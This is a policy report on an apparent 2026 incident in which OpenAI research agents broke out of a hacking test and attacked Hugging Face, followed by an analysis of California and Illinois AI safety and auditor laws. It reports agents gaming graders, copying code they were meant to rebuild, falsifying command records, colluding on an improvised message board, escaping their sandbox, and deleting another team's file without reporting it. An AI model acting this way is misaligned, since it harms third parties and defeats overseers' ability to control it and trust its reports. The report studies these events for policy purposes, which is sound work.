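OpenAI gave an example from its own training. An agent had to write its own version of a software library, a package of reusable code, without seeing the original code. It could send inputs to the original and see the outputs. A flaw in the setup let the agent reach the original code, and it submitted an exact copy. The agent received a reward because its submission matched the original, so the training reinforced copying instead of the skill at rebuilding the library that OpenAI had wanted to reward.

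OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that both this kind of cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems had increased during the training runs behind the incident. It said ordinary cheating had escalated into the July attack because of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

No model had ever solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Part of that gap may arise because an agent that solves its task has less reason to keep running, and so less chance of finding the board.

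OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. It had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, but in rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat over the training run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as passing data that the agents should not have shared, rose sharply.

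The outside researchers agreed with much of this, including the role of impossible tasks and the finding that agents tried to fool automated graders far more than they tried to fool people. They differed on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The researchers' conclusion is more troubling for anyone who relies on automated checks, because it means the agents already had the answers and were trying to learn how cheating is detected. It also better explains why the agents kept going after they had the flags. The difference is one of emphasis, though, since 89 of the 100 agents also mentioned solutions or records.

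OpenAI's account of the training is harder to check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR thinks a fuller inquiry needs to search the training data for similar incidents and run experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. The three researchers could do neither. OpenAI's description of the combination as rare is also hard to reconcile with its own evidence that the cheating and the probing had been growing in training for some time. Much of the behaviour in the July attack had appeared before, though not at that scale.

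OpenAI also argued that the safeguards in its products would have caught the activity. It said its filters would have flagged ExploitGym work as dangerous, and that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each run OpenAI tested. Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The claim is plausible for customers' use of the products, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI's own laboratory, where tests like ExploitGym run without the filters.

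### How often agents cheat in controlled tests

One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role, the UK's AI Security Institute released results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in records of cybersecurity tests, and it regards the results as minimum figures because the monitor may have missed some cases.

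All five models tried to cheat, at rates given in *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 60 runs (12.6%). GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. When the testers asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

One of the institute's cases looks like a small version of the July incident. A setup mistake had made a task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The case is useful support for OpenAI's explanation because it happened in a different organisation's sandbox and without a message board. The institute was careful not to infer that the models intended to deceive anyone.

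By December, the AI safety and security testing company Gray Swan had figures for newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on ordinary tasks and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

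OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The British institute reached a similar view in July, when it found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats.

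The British tests asked models to hack within limits, while Gray Swan's tasks were everyday work, so the two sets of results don't show a fall from 12.6% to around 1% at OpenAI. Neither set covers the research model that led the July attack. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) states the usual reason for caring about minor cheating. That claim may well be right, but measuring cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't establish it.

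Even at a rate of 0.8%, 10,000 runs would produce about 80 cheats, and in July the agents could read each other's messages. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating starts and spreads among agents, using 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

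Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because the experiments controlled what each agent saw, they can show that exposure causes cheating. The July records can't show this because, although almost every agent on the board joined the attack, there was no comparable group without a board. However, Vaid's agents were cheating on an automated check, which is very different from breaking into a company.

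All such figures depend on someone recognising a cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, pointed out that human and AI judges can both be unreliable, and planted known shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This method would avoid much of the trouble the investigators had with Sol, but it only works in a test designed in advance, and nobody had planted the routes that the agents found in July.

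### Did the agents want to escape?

The agents escaped. Researchers examined the reasons of 100 agents, and 66 mentioned gaining infrastructure or credentials. Some wrote about increasing the general abilities of the "collective". Someone who read only those passages might reasonably conclude that the agents wanted freedom or power.

The rest of the record does not fit that reading well. The first outside page the agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker for a software project, and they soon began looking for material about their tests. Agents with impossible tasks dominated the message board, but a general wish to escape should have been about as common among agents with solvable tasks. Activity at Hugging Face fell on 12 July partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer on the servers, although many runs had also ended by then. The strongest evidence is that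 agents agreed to end their own runs to learn how the scorer worked, which an agent trying to get free would have little reason to do.

Pursuit of a test score better explains the agents' behaviour, but many agents were also working to raise other agents' scores, sometimes lowering their own to do so. OpenAI's training for collaboration may explain this, but the outside researchers could not confirm it. They also had no mandate to investigate what the same agents would have done with a different goal.

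The explanation is not especially reassuring, because Hugging Face lost the same code and credentials whatever the agents were after. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The evidence would not support a politician who cited the incident as a case of machines seeking their freedom. There would be much better grounds for citing it as a case of a company setting impossible tests, with weak isolation and nobody stopping the runs.

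## How California's existing safety law applied to the incident

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, had been in force since 1 January 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law covered OpenAI, but state officials concluded that the company had no duty to report the incident. If the incident was a focusing event, this was the most obvious problem in state law that it could have drawn attention to.

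### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above its computing threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the computing total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All these developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model they release. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

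These larger developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they identify and control catastrophic risks. It must cover their use of outside assessors, their response to critical safety incidents and their internal governance. It must also cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Each company largely decides what to promise, but it must then follow its framework and may not mislead the public about whether it does. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

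Companies must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

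An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the model was in internal use. OES may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the report is exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, OES must also produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The public might therefore not learn of an incident even when a company has reported it.

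### The definition and the July incident

SB 53's list of critical safety incidents relies on its definition of "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

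| Kind of incident on the list | What happened in July | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents took code and credentials from Hugging Face, which are not model weights | Any known access to a frontier model's weights, and an injury |
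| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Agents carried out a cyberattack that no human had ordered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days | An injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some records of their commands and tried to disguise their cheating | Arguably nothing, but the increase in catastrophic risk is hard to prove |

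The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, so legislators had foreseen roughly this kind of event. But for the categories on catastrophic harm and loss of control, they made reporting depend on the event's consequences. The July incident fell outside these categories because nobody was hurt.

Unlike the other categories, the deception category requires no injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it element by element in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve a task without hiding anything, and in July the public could not tell which.

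The August reports added to the evidence of deception. The outside researchers found that some transcripts contained falsified commands and that agents had spent days trying to make cheating look genuine to an automated scorer. It is still debatable whether fooling a scorer counts as getting round a developer's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI also said that no attempt it observed had changed the logs its monitors saw. That helps its case, but the statute refers to the use of deceptive techniques and doesn't clearly require them to succeed.

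Some press reports treated the law as inapplicable because the agents were taking a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion in the text is narrower: it appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement that the deception occur outside such an evaluation was arguably met.

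Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and a break-in with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass injury. One could answer that the statute requires evidence of increased risk rather than actual harm, and that agents breaking into a company's servers unprompted are such evidence. Their conclusion that the law arguably did not require a report still seems the better reading, but the question was closer by the end of August than when they wrote.

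### What the state told legislators

Bauer-Kahan's committee and the Assembly's select committee on cybersecurity held a joint hearing on 10 August, which they had scheduled before the summer's incidents reached the news. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director for homeland security, whether any reports had come in through the office's online portal. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

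Snow did not say which threshold. Bauer-Kahan listed several, including the 50-person and billion-dollar ones, and asked whether the law gave the state enough information to deal with cyber threats. Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Snow had already acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

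An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That fairly describes the law's purpose, but it doesn't address the deception category. Snow had testified 16 days before the reports on falsified commands came out. OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, declined to give a legal classification while the company was still investigating.

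Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that she read the law as leaving "gaping holes", but she overstated one of them. She said a loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars in damage to be covered. Under the statute, a single injury is enough for that category, though the July incident still fell outside it.

Her remark that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed is harder to interpret. Mission Local took her to mean the level of harm that triggers a report. She may have meant the size thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, since her later list included a spending threshold. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, which outsiders can't easily check because the reports are confidential.

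A wider duty to report would have added little to what the public learned about the break-in itself. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced it the next day. A 15-day deadline would have given it until 4 August to send the state a short, confidential report. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

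If the law had covered loss of control without injury, the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in late May and on 27 June could have led to a report to OES before the agents reached Hugging Face, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised how serious those warnings were.

Voluntary disclosure also depends on companies looking for incidents. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. The company found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected. One of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would have encouraged, but not required, Anthropic to report that model's part.

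### SB 1047 and the narrower law

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed much heavier duties on developers. It would have required them to undergo annual audits, determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, and keep the ability to shut the models down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing it in August 2024, calling the risks "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it the next month.

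In his veto message, quoted by KQED, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security". Anthropic's case involving a lesser model gives that objection some support. But SB 53, which Newsom later signed, also applies only to very large models, so the objection is a weak reason to prefer SB 53 to the vetoed bill.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a different approach. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the near-term priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener built SB 53 on those recommendations.

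A July 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly described a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, leaving time for enough auditors to enter the business. Legislators removed the requirement before Newsom signed the bill, and a September analysis for the Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom had earlier vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required audits, so California had twice come close to mandating them before any of OpenAI's agents escaped.

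Wiener seems to have become more critical of SB 53 over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several triggers for state involvement. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was running for Congress at the time, a seat he has since won, so he had both a record to defend and a reason to press the issue.

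Others with less at stake in the election also made the case. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that California could by now have been requiring companies to prevent losses of control and working out how to run mandatory audits. These claims about preparation are plausible, but they don't establish that an auditor would have stopped the July tests, because a yearly audit could easily have missed problems that began in May and led to a break-in by July.

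Defenders of the narrower law argue that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presented SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. Ziosi and coauthors similarly warned in November 2026 that acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

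This is a reasonable case for starting small, but it depends on the law collecting the evidence. The most informative AI incident of the year fell outside the reporting rules, and the state learned about it from company announcements. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need more information to judge whether an incident involved deception or increased risk, yet SB 53 makes those judgements a condition of getting the information. They proposed requiring light reports for many more kinds of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures in unreleased models.

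Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom's office, responded to the criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law should cover. But the department does not have to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the July incident, and legislators would have to act to change it.

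### What OpenAI asked for in August

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to strengthen SB 53. The post called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law.

OpenAI made two main requests. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, by which it meant conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

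The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in and would require no death, injury or billion-dollar loss. But a duty to monitor would not require OpenAI to tell anyone. Monitoring alone also would not have fixed the most important failure on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue. The definition also covers only outside victims, which leaves the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own package service to the separate request on cybersecurity.

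A year earlier, OpenAI had argued against separate state rules. On 11 August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane (2025) wrote Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. The web version, *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to California's 1970 environmental review law, which OpenAI blamed for making housing much harder to build. OpenAI also argued that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them.

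OpenAI got part of what it wanted in SB 53, which allows OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting rules. That may help explain how Lehane could later list SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, even though the company had lobbied against the bill.

OpenAI's change of position made some people suspicious. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura argued that large companies can absorb the cost of tougher rules more easily than their competitors can. OpenAI had said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On this view, if a company has already paid for stricter security, it benefits when the law makes everyone else pay too.

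SB 53's thresholds are the best reply to the suspicion that OpenAI's proposal is self-interested. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a startup that trains modest models has no duties under the law. OpenAI's 2025 letter had also asked California to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules. The reply is weaker for a young company that trains a very large model before it has much revenue. Such a company must already report critical safety incidents, and OpenAI's proposed monitoring could be a serious expense for it if legislators applied the duty to every frontier developer. The suspicion is a reasonable guess about motive, but the proposal could benefit OpenAI and still be good policy.

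### The reporting gap and the auditor laws

The most direct legal response to the July incident would have been to amend SB 53 so that developers had to report a loss of control even when nobody was hurt. OpenAI's August request, to monitor models in testing, was at least close to that. The auditor laws differed in kind. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* listed four bills that OpenAI endorsed on 9 September, on independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and biological threats. As described there, none of the four covered incident reporting.

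Audits are still relevant to the warnings OpenAI missed, and an auditor could check whether the company was following its published framework. Arnold and Llerena suggested in July that third-party auditors would be well placed to establish the facts after an incident like this one. So a legislator alarmed by the break-in could sensibly have voted for the auditor bills, even though they were not the obvious remedy.

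Ziosi and coauthors, writing two months after the signing, listed better incident reporting and a stronger system of outside assessment as separate tasks for California. Newsom also addressed wider reporting separately, in a September executive order. If legislators had written the auditor laws in response to the July incident, the laws would probably have addressed the reporting threshold that the incident exposed. They did not, which counts against the claim that the incident gave rise to the laws or shaped their content. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the incident helped the laws get passed and signed, because politicians who want to respond to an alarming event often use whatever bill is ready.

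## What the two auditor laws require

California's September 2026 auditor laws regulate auditors and place no duty on AI developers. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a requirement that neither law contains. Under the signed texts, the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, runs both schemes. GovBuddy reproduces the signed text of SB 813, but its summary describes an older draft in which a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would oversee AI development. Legislators removed that commission on 24 August, as the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, noted the next day in a letter opposing the bill.

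### What counts as a covered AI audit

Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as one that examines the controls, procedures or systems a company has set up internally for its AI, where it needs them in order to comply with state law.

The definition concerns a company's arrangements, so measuring how well a model can hack is not by itself a covered AI audit. A state law must also make those arrangements necessary. For a frontier developer, that law is most likely SB 53, which requires the largest companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI's framework promised that staff would escalate alerts from a cybersecurity test, an outsider who checked whether they did so would be conducting a covered AI audit. If no framework or statute dealt with such alerts, the same check would probably fall outside the definition.

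The August inquiry by Wijk and colleagues probably would not have counted as a covered AI audit either, since they studied the agents' behaviour and had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards. AB 1405 requires registration only for covered AI audits, so in 2029 a team could investigate another incident like July's without registering or taking on the duties that come with registration.

"State law" seems to mean California law. The signed text of AB 1405 requires auditors to list the California laws and regulations under which they work, and doesn't mention those of other states.

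### How an auditor becomes an IVO

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Auditors probably won't be able to apply for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) on that day, because the agency has to write the rules first. It has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The statute sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

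While writing the rules, the agency must consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. The agency chooses whom else to consult, and SB 813 lists universities, startups, labour groups and consumer groups, among other options.

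The working groups advise on the criteria and on the "identification of standards". An earlier draft would have had the state develop its own safety standards, but legislators removed that task along with the commission. The signed law does not specify how the agency is to identify a standard or what makes one official.

An auditor that wants to become an IVO must then send the agency its qualifications, evidence that it meets the published criteria, and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. It must also supply whatever documents the agency needs to verify the application. In setting its criteria, the agency has to consider at least four matters:

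- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify sound ways of measuring them;
- whether it has people with enough technical expertise;
- whether it can find and manage conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, with no reliance on them for its management or operations and no interference in its conclusions.

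An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but it may not accept terms that make the payment or its size depend on the result.

These are topics for the agency to consider, and the law does not specify years of experience, a number of past assessments or a particular accreditation. The agency's criteria could therefore be strict or lenient, and nobody will know which until it publishes them.

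The criteria also refer to an AI system or model "in operation", which may or may not include a research model under test inside a company. The phrase concerns the skills an applicant must show, so it would not stop an IVO from assessing such a model. But if the agency read the phrase narrowly, it could designate organisations that know released products well but have little knowledge of the kind of testing that went wrong in July.

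It is also unclear whether an IVO has to check legal compliance at all. CIO Dive described SB 813 as setting out how verification organisations can assess models for compliance with state law. The signed text defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing risk and explicitly lets it register without auditing compliance. Yet it also defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. An organisation that only tests models for dangerous abilities seems to fit the law's purpose better than its definitions. The agency will probably have to settle this before groups like METR know whether they can apply.

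An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to the information in its application. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security details. It does not have to describe what it found at any company, so legislators may not learn from the reports whether a developer failed an assessment.

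The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must cover conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, failure to follow standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. They must also cover lapses in cybersecurity, which is sensible because an IVO with access to unreleased models would be an attractive target for thieves.

### The register of auditors

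AB 1405 requires the agency to open its AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. Registration becomes mandatory on that date for anyone who wants to "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit."

Registration mostly requires auditors to disclose information about themselves. An auditor gives its business name and contact details, the laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications it holds, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards the auditor applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. Registration requires no examination or minimum experience. The agency publishes the information with a registration number and a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The auditor must display the number in its advertising and pay an annual fee, which the agency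 may not set above the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

The stricter rules concern the audits themselves. An auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and must assign a team with the skills for the job. It may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though ordinary payment for the audit does not count. It also may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed or ran for the client.

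AB 1405 also bars auditors from staffing an audit with anyone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. During an audit, the people conducting it may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client, but they may accept one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year.

At the end of the audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report with the scope, results and supporting evidence. Where appropriate, the report must suggest how to fix each deficiency. It must also state whether the company has followed its own safety protocols, to the extent that the audit covers them. The auditor has to list anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the information, systems or access it had. This is one of the most useful duties in either law, because it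 makes it harder for a company to restrict an auditor's access and then present the result as a clean audit. But AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the client, so the public and the state may never see it. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years.

Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their profession's standards. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the rules, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate.

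For other registered auditors, AB 1405 sets no fines, and the main penalty is removal from the register. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. It may also refer a violation to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain why and give the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

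AB 1405's central rule is that auditors must register, but its enforcement section refers only to violations by registered auditors. Selling covered AI audits without registering breaks the law, yet AB 1405 states no penalty for it, and the state cannot remove an auditor who isn't on the register. The attorney general may be able to act under some other law.

AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they report suspected violations to the agency, the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. It does not protect the client's employees, so someone at OpenAI who saw colleagues dismiss an alert would have to rely on other laws, such as SB 53's whistleblower rules.

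### What is compulsory and what is voluntary

Both laws treat developers mostly as possible clients of auditors. SB 813 states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit. AB 1405 does not require this either.

| Who | What they must do | What they may choose to do |
|---|---|---|
| Government Operations Agency | Write and publish the rules for IVOs by 1 January 2028; convene working groups; open the register by 1 January 2029 | Investigate a complaint about an auditor; adopt further professional standards |
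| Auditors | Register before offering or conducting covered AI audits from 1 January 2029; follow the conduct rules | Apply to become an IVO |
| IVOs | Report each year on their methods, funding and governance | Audit compliance with state law |
| Developers | Nothing under these two laws | Hire an IVO; undergo a covered AI audit |

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but does not decide the outcome. SB 813 does not make anyone liable solely for failing to comply with such a standard.

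### Illinois requires the audits

Illinois had already passed the strongest state audit law in the country. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of this kind. He signed it two days before OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the July incident cannot have prompted it. This doesn't settle what prompted California's laws, but it shows that a state could adopt a tougher measure without the incident.

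MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) summarised the signing as establishing first-in-the-nation standards for audits and assessments. California's claim to a national first is reasonable if it refers to state standards for the people who audit AI, but wrong if it refers to the duty to have an audit.

The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model above SB 53's computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The enrolled bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor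 the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

The company must give the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The company can insist on security measures, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises and forbidding copies. The auditor still has a legal right to the material, which the METR team did not have in August.

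The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to publish required documents and failing to follow the company's own framework.

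The audit tests whether the company met the law's requirements, which depend heavily on what the company has promised. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that audits confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor would have little to check if the company's framework were vague.

Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it would be similarly unclear whether its 72-hour reporting rule required OpenAI to report the July incident.

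### If July happened again in 2027 or 2029

If the same events had happened a year later, with an ignored alert in June 2027 and a break-in at another company in July, neither California law would have required anyone to examine the unreleased research model, the test environment or the response to the alert. SB 813 would have been in force for six months, but the agency would still have had nearly half a year to finish its rules, and there might have been no IVO to hire. The register might not have opened either. OpenAI could have invited an outside group to look at its tests, as it could have in 2026. The Illinois audits would not have begun.

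By July 2029 the register should be open, and the agency may have designated some IVOs. The answer under California law would still be no for all three. But if OpenAI chose to have a covered AI audit, the auditor would have to be on the register and meet AB 1405's rules on conflicts, competence and reporting. If the auditor found that staff had ignored an alert, its report to OpenAI would have to include any resulting deficiency within the audit's scope. Neither law would require the auditor to tell the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

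Illinois law would make a difference in 2029 if OpenAI still qualified as a large frontier developer there, because the company's first mandatory audit would have been due in 2028.

A framework under the Illinois law must cover catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI described the research model that was the main model in the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was probably large enough for the law to apply. An auditor would have to check whether OpenAI had done what it promised in its framework for such models. But the auditor would not have to test the model itself, and might not find out how readily the model attacked other companies.

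It is less clear whether an audit would cover the test environment. The Illinois law requires a framework to cover cybersecurity practices that protect the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering. In July, agents escaped their sandbox, but the weights stayed in place. A company could satisfy this part of the law by protecting its weights well and still run agents in an insecure sandbox. The auditor would have to examine the sandbox only if it bore on another commitment, such as a promise about how the company isolates dangerous tests.

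The agents reached the internet from the rebuilt service 11 days after staff received the alert. An annual auditor would probably not have been there during those 11 days to correct the decision to let the run continue.

An audit from the year before might have helped more. The auditor could have asked who was allowed to stop a test, which alerts on-call staff had to pass on, and whether anyone checked that they did. OpenAI tightened its rules on these matters after the attack. If an auditor had persuaded it to do so sooner, the June alert might have ended the run. That is a guess, but it is more plausible than an auditor spotting the attack itself.

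A voluntary assessment would have been most useful between 5 and 7 July, after the package service failed and before the tests resumed. An outsider who saw both the on-call staff's records from 27 June and the findings on the outage could have told OpenAI's incident leaders about the message board.

Such an assessor would have needed a contract and access beforehand, since two days would hardly have been enough to arrange them and review the records.

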